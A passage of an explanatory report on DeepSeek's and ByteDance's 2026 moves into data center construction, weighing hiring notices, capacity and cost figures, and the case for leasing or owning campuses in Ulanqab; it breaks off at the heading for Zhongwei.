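# DeepSeek and ByteDance expand into data center construction and operations

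## What was reported, and what a data center project involves

In 2026 two Chinese technology companies, DeepSeek and ByteDance, took steps toward building and running their own data centers. A data center is a building or campus that houses servers along with their power supply, cooling and network links. An AI company needs a lot of data center space to develop its models and run them for customers, and it can either rent that space or build it. ByteDance rents nearly all the space it uses in China, and Chinese reporters have usually described DeepSeek as dependent on outside computing too.

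On 12 August 2026, Ma reported in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek had advertised on its website for engineers to work on large-scale data center construction. The jobs were in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km northwest of Beijing. DeepSeek wanted people from electrical engineering, heating and ventilation, automation, energy, communications, computer science, environmental engineering and civil engineering. The article also reported that ByteDance had set up new subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region. An unnamed industry source told Yicai that companies now compete for land, power and networks as well as for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

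Hangzhou-based DeepSeek develops large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. It became famous in early 2025 when it released an open-source model that rivaled the leading American ones and had reportedly needed a fraction of their computing resources (Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*). It took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan according to the Beijing Daily article *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？* (孙, 2026). The Russian trade report *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the round at $7 billion and the company's value at about $50 billion.

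ByteDance, which owns the video app TikTok and the cloud computing business Volcano Engine, starts from a very different position. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 1,000 Chinese data centers and 60 suppliers and estimated the country's capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. ByteDance occupied about a fifth of it, nearly all leased, according to 鞭牛士's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026). That comes to almost 5 gigawatts, though ByteDance is private and outsiders can only estimate the figure. In September the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was talking to local data center providers about another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab alone, which would more than double its Chinese total.

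### Parts, sizes and terms

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, and distribution equipment with backup batteries carries the power to the server racks. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which moving air or piped liquid must carry away. Fiber-optic cables connect the servers to one another and the site to the outside world. One example is a project that the state telecom company China Unicom started in Ulanqab on 26 September 2026. It will have three computing buildings and a 110-kilovolt substation on about 5.5 hectares, at a planned cost of 2 billion yuan, according to *【走一线 改文风】冬季不停工 乌兰察布算力项目建设忙* (2026) in the regional newspaper Inner Mongolia Daily (内蒙古日报). Its planned size is about 80 MW.

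A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Builders state the size of a data center in these units because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. *DeepSeek开招土木老哥*, an article from the Chinese AI news site 量子位, compares 1 GW to the output of one large nuclear reactor or the average demand of an industrial city of a million people. According to the article, even data centers the industry called "hyperscale" typically had 50 to 100 MW before the AI boom.

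A data center's size in megawatts can refer to either IT power or total power. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses, while total power is everything the site draws. The 80 MW of the Unicom project is IT power. Total power divided by IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). At an illustrative PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of IT power draws 100 × 1.2 = 120 MW, and the extra 20 MW goes to cooling and losses. If the 100 MW is total power instead, the servers get 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 MW. Reporters put DeepSeek's planned campus at 1 GW, but it is unclear from the coverage whether that is IT power or total power. At the same PUE, the computing equipment would get about 167 MW less if the figure is total power, a difference about twice the size of the Unicom project.

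The IT power of a site is often unpublished, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI does this using satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment. Its directory entry *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, updated at the end of October 2026, lists 221 MW of IT power for one campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI estimates the computing power there at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the mixed or unfamiliar chips inside would match that many Nvidia H100s. It thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance.

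The campus belongs to VNET, a data center landlord. In wholesale leasing, the landlord rents out whole halls or buildings with power and cooling, and the tenant supplies the servers. In self-build, the company commissions the data center and owns it. According to SemiAnalysis, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both owned and leased sites, while Huawei builds almost everything it uses in China. Outsiders can find the two arrangements hard to tell apart because a wholesale tenant may also send its own engineers to install and maintain the servers.

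A data center's location depends partly on the kind of computing it does. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Delays matter more for inference because users notice slow answers, while a training run can go on for weeks without anyone waiting for a reply. This fits the pattern Yicai's industry source described, with training in remote areas where land and electricity cost less and the more urgent inference work closer to the developed regions. VNET's description of its Ulanqab campus as a place for large language models and training-related work is consistent with that pattern.

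A company that chooses to build a data center needs a site, a local company to hold it, land, permits and a power supply before it can build much. Then it has to construct the halls, fill them with chips and find enough work to keep the chips busy. The firm evidence about DeepSeek and ByteDance comes mostly from the early steps, hiring and company registration, while the impressive numbers relate to the last ones.

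### The order of events in 2026

Some of the evidence comes from notices published by DeepSeek and ByteDance (called "company statements" below), and some from registries and local governments ("public record"). Most of the large figures come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously ("unnamed sources").

- April, company statement: DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab for the first time. The two posts were for a senior data center delivery manager and a senior data center operations engineer, according to 香港中通社's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency dispatch.
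- June, company statements: DeepSeek advertised for a data center design and planning engineer. On 17 June ByteDance invited firms to put themselves forward for testing its self-built data centers in mainland China. The buildings would have about 22 to 60 MW of IT capacity each, according to 华尔街见闻's *字节跳动发布自建数据中心机房综合测试服务供应商意向征询*.
- 21 July, public record: ByteDance's main Beijing company set up two subsidiaries in Zhongwei. The date comes from the longer Chinese version of the Yicai report, by the same reporter, 马 (2026), in *DeepSeek招土木工程师，科技大厂争锋延伸至传统资源领域*.
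- 30 July, unnamed sources: Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add 1 GW in Ulanqab.
- 11 and 12 August, company statement: Yicai reported on DeepSeek's notice for a data center team, first in Chinese and then in English.
- Early September, unnamed sources: Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei AI chips for the site, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a stock listing in Shanghai, according to 虎嗅's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026).
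- Mid-November, public record: Ulanqab had approved 34 computing projects, and builders had broken ground on 30 of them.

Almost everything in later articles about DeepSeek's campus comes from Bloomberg's July report. The fullest retelling is 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that DeepSeek would build a new facility and also rent capacity from other companies. Two of them said it was pushing to have at least part of the computing power running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Nobody could tell Bloomberg which chips DeepSeek would use, and the company did not respond to a request for comment. At 1 GW, the site would be far larger than anything a Chinese company then had in operation, though American companies had projects of 3 and 5 GW under way. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was also working on 1 GW.

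The retellings disagree on how rented capacity fits into DeepSeek's plan, which affects how much it means to build. The Hong Kong agency describes the rented capacity as additional to the data center DeepSeek builds itself. 虎嗅's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), an essay from early August, describes a single gigawatt that DeepSeek will reach by building and leasing in parallel. If the essay is right, DeepSeek could reach its gigawatt largely by signing leases. It would also find the target date much easier to meet, since several landlords are already building in the city.

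Later reports tended to present the plan with less caution. On 1 September, 人民網's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026), on the Japanese-language site of the state newspaper People's Daily, stated as fact that DeepSeek was putting its new funds directly into a small city in Inner Mongolia. In mid-October, the headline of 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put 40 billion yuan into the city. The body of that article still attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter, and the 40 billion is what the reported chips would cost at a price quoted in the press. Neither article looks like independent confirmation. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* notes that DeepSeek has not publicly announced the project, and the industry directory Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab* entry lists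 the site as "planned", with no public location.

### Reading the notices

DeepSeek's own words are therefore the best evidence of what it intends, and there are three sets of them.

The April posts offered between 10,000 and 30,000 yuan a month, paid fourteen times a year. Hires would manage projects and give technical support from a data center's initiation and construction through its delivery and operation. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* took this to mean that DeepSeek would build one. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, more cautiously described only a growing data center presence. Xu had long considered the ability to run its own data centers one of DeepSeek's advantages, and had assumed that they were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that DeepSeek only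 rents.

DeepSeek may also have been in Ulanqab before any of this. The city's big data bureau has listed DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among companies with model-training projects there, and *这座五线小城，挤满了AI大厂？* (2026), a July report in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), names the same four. The August essay in 虎嗅 infers that DeepSeek had probably been using someone else's halls. If so, the April posts may have been partly about looking after servers in rented space, which a wholesale tenant has to do anyway.

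The June post is harder to explain that way. DeepSeek was looking for someone to help plan campuses and halls, review the designs for power, cooling, racks and networks, write technical standards, choose equipment, and work with design institutes and builders. The post set no minimum experience but had a separate track for people with seven years or more. The work would involve infrastructure "from MW to GW" scale. 量子位 concluded that a DeepSeek computing center had entered early planning. That is a fair guess, though a company might also hire for this role before it has a specific site in mind, or to supervise a landlord building a data center to its requirements.

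The August notice makes the broadest claims. "Every generation encounters its own infrastructure revolution," DeepSeek wrote, naming railways, power grids and the internet as earlier ones and very large AI computing clusters as today's. It told applicants they would be building the infrastructure that future AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will depend on. According to the technology news site TechNode, the roles cover planning, construction, testing and operations. Recruits would move from traditional data centers to AI computing centers, from air cooling to liquid cooling, and from megawatt rooms to gigawatt campuses.

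Of the fields listed, civil engineering most strongly suggests construction rather than leasing, because a tenant needs electrical and cooling engineers to check what the landlord has provided but has much less use for people who know about foundations and structures. According to 凤凰网科技, Bloomberg reported that new staff would help build a gigawatt-scale campus, citing a notice that was already online at the end of July and is probably the same one. The wording about gigawatt campuses that 马 quotes is looser. It describes the range of projects an engineer might join and doesn't commit DeepSeek to a site, date, budget or chip.

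Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) argue in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that postings are a direct source on Chinese AI labs' strategies, because the labs have to reveal what skills they are looking for to hire the right people. DeepSeek's notices are therefore good evidence that it wants the ability to plan, build and run data centers, and that it wants some of the staff in Ulanqab. They are not evidence that it has land, a permit or a grid connection there, and it could fill every post and still end up renting data centers.

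Epoch AI estimates the cost of the VNET campus at $8.4 billion for 221 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt including chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt with the most advanced chips at around $50 billion, though building in China is usually cheaper than in the United States. At either price, the roughly $7 billion that DeepSeek raised in June would pay for less than a fifth of a one-gigawatt campus. Given that gap, the reported plan for a stock listing makes more sense, and so does a mix of building and leasing.

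ByteDance has published less about its plans than DeepSeek, but its June call for testing firms is firmer than anything from DeepSeek in one respect, because it covers work an owner needs when a building is nearly ready. The work includes checking the equipment in finished halls, measuring their energy efficiency and running all the systems together. ByteDance called the data centers self-built. However, the call was for a pool of firms to draw on later, with start dates to follow, and it listed no sites. Public records show only that the subsidiaries in Zhongwei and Ulanqab exist and what business they may do. Yicai inferred the link to computing infrastructure, which is plausible given the two cities.

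Ulanqab's figures show that a planned data center, or even one with a signed agreement, may not have been built. By mid-October 2026 the city had signed 109 computing projects with more than 25 GW of IT power, according to 金融界's *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026). The 34 projects with approval in mid-November came to 6.6 GW. The first count is cumulative and includes sites that are already running, so the two are not quite comparable, but the gap is still very wide. Builders had spent 30.4 billion yuan of the 130.8 billion that the approved projects are supposed to cost. 内蒙古日报 describes only one of the 34 by name, China Unicom's, so DeepSeek's absence from the article is weak evidence that it has no approved project there. A DeepSeek campus could be among the other 33, perhaps under a landlord's name, or it could still be waiting for approval.

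## Deciding whether to rent or own

A company that needs more computing power can buy it from a cloud provider, lease finished data center space from a landlord, have a landlord construct a building to its specifications, or build its own. The choice determines who pays for what, who loses money when space is empty, and how soon the chips can start running.

| Arrangement | Who pays for land, building and power equipment | Who pays for servers | Who bears the risk of empty space | When capacity arrives |
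|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Cloud provider, or the provider's landlord | Cloud provider | Provider, except for what the customer has committed to buy | At once, if the provider has spare chips |
| Wholesale leasing | Landlord | Tenant | Landlord until the lease starts, then the tenant | As soon as the tenant can install its servers |
| Building made to order | Landlord, once the tenant has signed | Tenant | Mostly the tenant, from the agreed handover date | After construction, often within a year in China |
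| Self-build | The company | The company | The company | After construction, plus the time to get land, permits and a grid connection |

In practice these arrangements overlap. A cloud computing customer that wants a great many chips may have to sign a contract lasting several years. In May 2026 Hec Tech, a part-owner of the data center landlord Chindata, announced a five-year contract to supply one corporate client with AI computing services for 16 to 19 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026). That is more than 3 billion yuan a year. If the client has promised to pay the full amount, it carries much of an owner's risk, even though it will own nothing when the contract ends.

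Bulk leases also tend to become build-to-order projects, because landlords have limited finished space. In its second-quarter results, VNET (2026) reported 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of June, of which customers were using 744 MW. The other 263 MW was spread over all its sites, and much of it was probably in new halls that tenants had already booked. Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) records that customers used 92.5% of the capacity in halls that had been open for some time. A tenant that wants 500 MW therefore has to wait for the landlord to build, although one that wants 20 MW can move in quickly.

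GDS, the other big Chinese landlord with a US listing, said in the earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) that the space customers were moving into during 2026 reflected bookings from the year before. It expected them to take up 235 MW in 2026 and more than twice that in 2027, mostly in the second half. A customer who signed in the summer of 2026 might therefore wait a year or more.

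A company that builds its own data center would not necessarily wait longer for construction than one that rents. Construction in China typically takes 6 to 12 months, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Getting a grid connection and government approval slows down a newcomer, while an established landlord may already have both. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg article that draws on BloombergNEF research, notes that in some parts of China the grid connection takes longer than the data center does, and that large projects now need national approval before construction can begin.

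### ByteDance as a tenant

SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance rents nearly all of its Chinese capacity. The estimate comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), for which Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi tried to identify the tenants of each building. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, as they point out, so the figure for ByteDance's share of that total depends on the accuracy of their count. The estimate of how much of its own capacity ByteDance rents looks more reliable, since landlords' order books are consistent with it.

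Renting on this scale is unusual. Worldwide, the largest cloud and internet companies own more than half of the capacity they use, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*.

In early 2026 ByteDance gave VNET a record order for about 500 MW in China, according to people familiar with the deal cited by Cao and Cai in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*. Neither company commented, but VNET's own figures are consistent with the report. By August it had won 862 MW of wholesale orders in 2026, including about 345 MW in the second quarter from an unnamed cloud provider. The remaining 517 MW or so came in the months before and after that quarter, and is enough to include one order of the reported size. At the end of September 2025 VNET had 783 MW in service and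 customers were using 582 MW, so it had at most about 200 MW free and would have had to build the other 300 MW.

The reported talks over another 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab are ten times as large and much less certain. 鞭牛士 mentions them in one sentence, without a provider, price or date. In late August, according to 快科技, five landlords signed agreements in one district of Ulanqab for AI data centers of 2, 1.5, 1.3, 1 and 0.5 GW, a total of 6.3 GW. VNET took the largest, and Chindata, which already has ByteDance as a tenant elsewhere, took the 1 GW site. These agreements are circumstantial support for the report, because their total is close to what ByteDance was reportedly discussing a few weeks later. No source connects the two, but landlords rarely plan that much space in one place without a large tenant in mind. If both figures describe the same buildings, adding them would count the capacity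 twice.

Both reports point to more renting. To reach 5 GW by itself, ByteDance would need about 83 to 227 buildings at the 22 to 60 MW per building mentioned in its June call for testing firms. It also relies on developers abroad. In Brazil, developers are building a campus for it at the port of Pecém, and in November ByteDance was considering a second phase and looking for developers to build it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

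This seems to conflict with a remark by Wu and colleagues that older Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have operated their own data centers "for a while". Part of the explanation is probably that "operated" can also describe a tenant looking after its own servers. But ByteDance does own some buildings. A post on the technology blog BestHub, which relies on figures circulating online, dates ByteDance's first data center to 2018, in Huailai near Beijing, with room for 50,000 servers in the first phase and 90,000 more in the second. Until then, the company had mainly rented. Chen reported in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China* that it has since committed 4.5 billion yuan to a computing center in Datong.

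ByteDance could own a few sites like these and still lease "nearly all" of its capacity. If it owned 5% of its Chinese capacity, which is only a guess at what the phrase allows, that would be about 240 MW, or four large buildings of the kind in the June call. ByteDance has built data centers for years as a sideline. The 2026 news would matter most if that sideline were growing faster than its leasing, but leasing appears to be growing faster, based on the reported figures.

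### Where ByteDance's money goes

ByteDance has repeatedly raised its spending plans. Late in 2025, it discussed a preliminary 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan for AI capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. By May, the plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of them attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and to rising memory chip prices, which raise spending without adding computing capacity.

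Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported, again from unnamed sources, that the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion. That is around 475 billion yuan, about three times the first plan. There has been no report since that ByteDance settled on this figure. In September Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) still gave the plan as about 200 billion yuan, while Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, described the $70 billion as something the company was weighing. At $70 billion a year, ByteDance would spend $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with the $20 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent in the second quarter of 2026, by SemiAnalysis's count.

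ByteDance can afford to spend more than almost any other Chinese company, but doing so strains its finances. Bloomberg's sources expected it to cover much of the spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025. Profit in the first half of 2026 fell to $20 billion as AI spending rose, even though revenue grew about 30% to $120 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, profit for the full year would be $40 billion, a little over half of a $70 billion budget.

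The loan that Dina describes would help with the rest. Banks offered more than $30 billion for a facility that had started at $20 billion. The opening margin was 0.68 percentage points over the benchmark dollar interest rate, and the loan would run for three years, with an option to extend to five. When Dina wrote in early September, ByteDance had not yet signed it, and the only stated use was "general corporate purposes".

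ByteDance would still have an enormous capital budget if it rented every data center it used, because it would still have to buy the servers. These sums alone therefore don't show that it is becoming a builder. Rent usually counts as a running cost, not capital expenditure. The share of the budget spent on buildings and their electrical equipment depends on how the cost of a data center divides between the facility and the servers inside it.

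### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI expects the VNET campus in Ulanqab to reach 700 MW at a cost of $26.5 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, chips included. Its figures for the earlier stages give the same rate, apart from rounding, so it evidently applied a roughly fixed cost per megawatt. The $38 billion is therefore a modeled estimate rather than a figure from VNET's accounts. As a rough check, Data Centre Magazine puts ByteDance's Brazilian campus at $39 billion for close to 1 GW, though it does not break that figure down and the chips there may well be different.

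For the building alone there are better numbers, and they agree surprisingly well:

- GDS told investors that its new capacity costs around 20 million yuan per megawatt to build.
- The projects that Ulanqab had approved by mid-November also average about 20 million yuan per megawatt.
- China Unicom's project in the city comes to 25 million yuan per megawatt.

None of these budgets can include many AI servers, which would cost several times as much. So the building and its power and cooling equipment should cost about 20 to 25 billion yuan ($3 billion to $4 billion) per gigawatt. A report by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which Cao and Cai cite, gives a higher estimate of several billion dollars for a typical 500 MW project. Even if the building cost $10 billion per gigawatt, the servers and networks would still make up nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's total. Based on the Chinese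 figures, they make up more than nine-tenths.

At roughly $35 billion per gigawatt of AI servers, $70 billion, the highest reported figure for ByteDance's annual spending, would fill about 2 GW of rented halls. Filling the 5 to 6 GW under discussion in Ulanqab would cost $175 billion to $210 billion, or two and a half to three years of spending at that rate. Some of the space might hold ordinary servers, which are cheaper. Even so, ByteDance seems more likely to be reserving space for several years than planning for 2027 alone.

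### What DeepSeek could afford

DeepSeek has a history of owning servers. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, ran a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which its engineers described in the 2024 paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. They used a cheaper version of the chip that plugs into fairly ordinary servers, and designed the network and software to compensate for its weaknesses. They reported that this came close to the performance of Nvidia's own A100 systems at half the cost and with 40% less energy. The chips would have drawn about 3 MW together, so running them was real experience but is little evidence of how DeepSeek would handle building a campus more than 300 times as large.

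Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek as part of a wider trend. They collected 1,604 job postings from six Chinese AI companies, with a snapshot of the companies' career sites in late June 2026, and concluded that startups were renting from cloud providers and building data centers at the same time. The clearest evidence comes from two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Moonshot. MiniMax wanted people to help build "company-level self-built data centers". Moonshot had one posting for buying cloud computing, another for procuring data centers, and a third for coordinating work across public cloud and the company's own computing centers.

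The study's only evidence on DeepSeek was a data center operations role in Inner Mongolia and a related posting shared on X. On that evidence alone, Moonshot and MiniMax were more openly committed than DeepSeek to building their own data centers. The August notice has since made DeepSeek's intentions the clearest of the three. Moonshot's second posting is weaker evidence of plans to build than it might seem, because procuring a data center can also mean leasing one.

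DeepSeek's June funding round raised 51 billion yuan and valued the company at 400 billion, according to Liu (2026) in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. The investors included DeepSeek's founder, Tencent, NetEase and JD.com. At Epoch AI's rate, a full gigawatt would cost about 258 billion yuan, nearly two-thirds of that valuation, so DeepSeek can't pay for it by selling a small number of additional shares.

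It doesn't have to pay for everything at once, however. Suppose that DeepSeek spent the entire 51 billion on computing, that the building cost 20 billion yuan per gigawatt, and that the servers cost 238 billion:

- If it put up buildings for the full gigawatt first, it would have 31 billion yuan left for servers, enough to fill about 130 MW. The remaining 870 MW would stand empty until it found more money.
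- If it leased all its space and bought only servers, it could fill about 214 MW, before paying any rent.
- If it built in phases, putting up only as much as it could fill, it would get about 198 MW, complete with the buildings.

The real numbers would be lower, since DeepSeek also plans to at least double the size of every department and has to keep paying for the computing it already uses. But the comparison holds up fairly well if the costs change. A company that owns its data centers gives up a lot of computing if it builds them far ahead of its chips, but only about 8% of what it could have leased if it builds in phases. Those phases can be quite small. Epoch AI estimates that the first building to open on VNET's campus has a capacity of 38 MW and a cost of $1.4 billion.

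Building in phases also fits DeepSeek's reported target date, by which only part of the gigawatt has to be running. 快科技 puts the reported Huawei order of at least 160,000 chips at 40 billion yuan, about a sixth of what servers for a full gigawatt would cost at Epoch AI's rate. That looks like the budget for a first stage, but it would still use up most of the June funding round.

Beyond that, DeepSeek would need outside funding, which it could raise through a stock listing or debt. Debt suits the building better than the chips, because a lender can expect another company to want a building with a working power connection in ten years, when today's chips will be close to worthless. DeepSeek could also share ownership. When Chindata's Chinese business was sold for 28 billion yuan in 2025, Hec Tech took 30%, its parent company 35%, and outside investors the rest. A DeepSeek campus could have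 a similar structure, with an energy company or a landlord owning most of the building and DeepSeek owning the servers. Nobody has reported such a plan, but the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from a lease, and DeepSeek would still need the engineers it is hiring.

### The case for renting

Renting a data center leaves an AI company's money free for chips, which it is short of, but the tenant also pays the landlord's profit. One landlord, GDS, told investors that it expects a return on equity of around 20% on its new investment, over a six-year cycle that ends with selling the finished assets (call transcript in StatementDog, *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

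That applies only to the building, which is the cheap part of a data center. Even if the landlord earned 20% a year on the full cost of a gigawatt building, and not just on the part it paid for with its own money, its profit would be about 4 billion yuan a year. The servers inside would have cost around 238 billion yuan. If they stay useful for five years, they lose about 4 billion yuan of their value every month. A company that built for itself to save the landlord's margin would lose a whole year's saving if its chips sat unused for one extra month as a result. Speed and reliability are worth far more than a good price on the building, and experienced landlords have an advantage in both. DeepSeek has no record of building and running large sites, which S&P Global's *China Data Centers* (2025) gives as the reason smaller operators struggle to win contracts from big technology companies.

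The landlord also takes on the debt. VNET owed about 23.4 billion yuan in mid-2026, roughly twice the revenue it expected for the year, and planned to spend another 10 to 12 billion on construction, according to Pulse 2.0's *VNET* (2026). If demand for AI disappoints, companies like this will bear much of the loss. BloombergNEF's analysts see a real risk that enthusiasm for the western computing regions will lead to the overcapacity already seen in other Chinese industries. Tenants whose leases are ending could then negotiate better terms. Everlyn and colleagues report that landlords already compete heavily on price. They call ByteDance the most important customer for every wholesale landlord in the country, so it should get better terms than anyone.

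Renting outside China has also given Chinese companies access to chips they couldn't buy at home. *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (The Online Citizen, March 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, described leasing computing power abroad as a legal way around US restrictions on direct sales. SemiAnalysis expects big Chinese companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. This advantage doesn't extend to a campus in Inner Mongolia, but it helps explain why ByteDance has become so used to renting.

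### The case for owning

The calculation about idle chips can also favor owning, because a landlord may not have space when the tenant needs it. Capacity has run short in Ulanqab before. Alibaba Cloud, which opened its first project there in 2020, ran out when demand took off in late 2023, according to Caixin Global. If ByteDance does take 5 or 6 GW from the city's landlords, DeepSeek will be competing for space with a much larger customer that has first call on most of the new buildings. Owning its site could then be faster for DeepSeek, even with a slow start.

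DeepSeek has more reason than ByteDance to worry about depending on suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are among the domestic cloud providers that rent computing to Chinese startups, and both develop models that compete with DeepSeek's. Either can raise prices or serve its own teams first when chips are scarce. Leasing data center halls from an independent landlord avoids most of this risk, so this is a stronger argument against using the cloud than against renting in general.

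High-Flyer's savings on Fire-Flyer came from choosing the servers and designing the network around them, which a wholesale tenant can also do. Owning the building adds control over things like the cooling system, the layout of the halls and the order in which they open. DeepSeek may want that control if its next clusters will need designs that no landlord offers yet, and the mention of liquid cooling in its August notice suggests that it does. But a landlord building to order would accept many of the same specifications, particularly from a tenant with its own engineers to write them.

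The best argument for ByteDance to own its data centers is its low borrowing cost. It can borrow at 0.68 percentage points over the benchmark rate, but when it rents, it is in effect paying landlords whose shareholders expect a return of about 20%. That difference adds up over the life of a building, and ByteDance needs enough space that it could keep a construction team busy for years. Its largest Chinese rivals all own part of the space they use. At the GDS rate, a gigawatt of buildings would cost about a tenth of ByteDance's 200-billion-yuan budget for 2026.

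If ByteDance owned its data centers, it would give up the ability to leave. An owner that overestimates its needs has to find tenants or pay for empty halls, in a region where dozens of other projects would also be looking for customers. ByteDance already rents almost 5 GW, so it might be sensible to own enough to cover the demand it is sure of and lease the rest. The modest buildings in its June call for testing firms would suit that approach. DeepSeek has far less money and one large site in prospect, so leasing is the more natural way for it to begin. It could build its own halls later, as the funds and chips arrive.

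## Choosing a site: why Ulanqab and Zhongwei

Electricity matters most in choosing a site for a large data center, and cheap wind and solar power helped draw the industry to both Ulanqab and Zhongwei. But other Chinese regions have cheap power too. A large data center also needs land with room to expand, a cool climate, fast network links, water, staff, little risk of natural disasters, and a supportive local government, and these conditions help explain why companies chose these two cities.

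### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city only in the Chinese administrative sense, covers 54,500 square kilometers, about as much as Croatia, and has fewer than 1.7 million people, according to 着陆TouchBase's *在乌兰察布，89个数据中心跟羊抢水喝* (2026), a critical article about its data centers. The article says a gigawatt campus takes up at least several thousand mu, which is well over 100 hectares. Actual projects use less land. VNET plans about 1.3 GW of IT capacity on 73 hectares, according to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026). That is 56 hectares per gigawatt, and China Unicom's project needs about 69. At those rates, the 25 GW the city has signed would cover 14 to 17 square kilometers, around 0.03% of its area. Ulanqab has enough land, though flat plots near a substation could run short.

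Ulanqab's average annual temperature is 4.3°C, according to 着陆TouchBase, and its summer average is only 18.8°C, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms* (2026). Operators can therefore cool their servers with cold outdoor air for nearly ten months a year. People's Daily Online estimates that this cuts energy consumption by 30%, while 着陆TouchBase applies the same percentage only to the electricity used for cooling. The second figure is more plausible, because if cold air saved 30% of all the energy at a site with a PUE of 1.2, the site's PUE would be about 1.7 without it, which is very poor for a modern data center.

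Engineers from Beijing can visit Ulanqab and return the same day. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) gives the train time as 1 hour and 50 minutes, and other reports are within ten minutes of that. 快科技 considers the short trip the city's most important advantage, because AI developers often need to debug their servers and manage their clusters in person. The location suits ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing, and DeepSeek, which advertised its data center jobs in both Beijing and Ulanqab.

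The main natural hazards are drought and dust. A VNET executive who scouted the area in 2022 recalled occasional sandstorms, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). Dust clogs filters, which is a particular problem for buildings that draw in outside air.

The local government started courting the industry early. In 2017 it set up a big data administration and began laying two direct fiber-optic cables to Beijing, though its industrial park had very few companies to use them, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). Alibaba broke ground on its first data center there the following year.

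DeepSeek's progress with this government is less clear. On 8 August 2026, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had been discussing possible cooperation with the local authorities, but that neither side had committed to a data center. In the meantime, the company was leasing a limited amount of computing equipment from local providers. The article's unnamed sources spoke to China Daily directly, so it does more than repeat Bloomberg's July report. If the article is right, DeepSeek was then renting both the servers it used in Ulanqab and the space that housed them, and was further from building a data center than most of the coverage suggested.

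### Zhongwei

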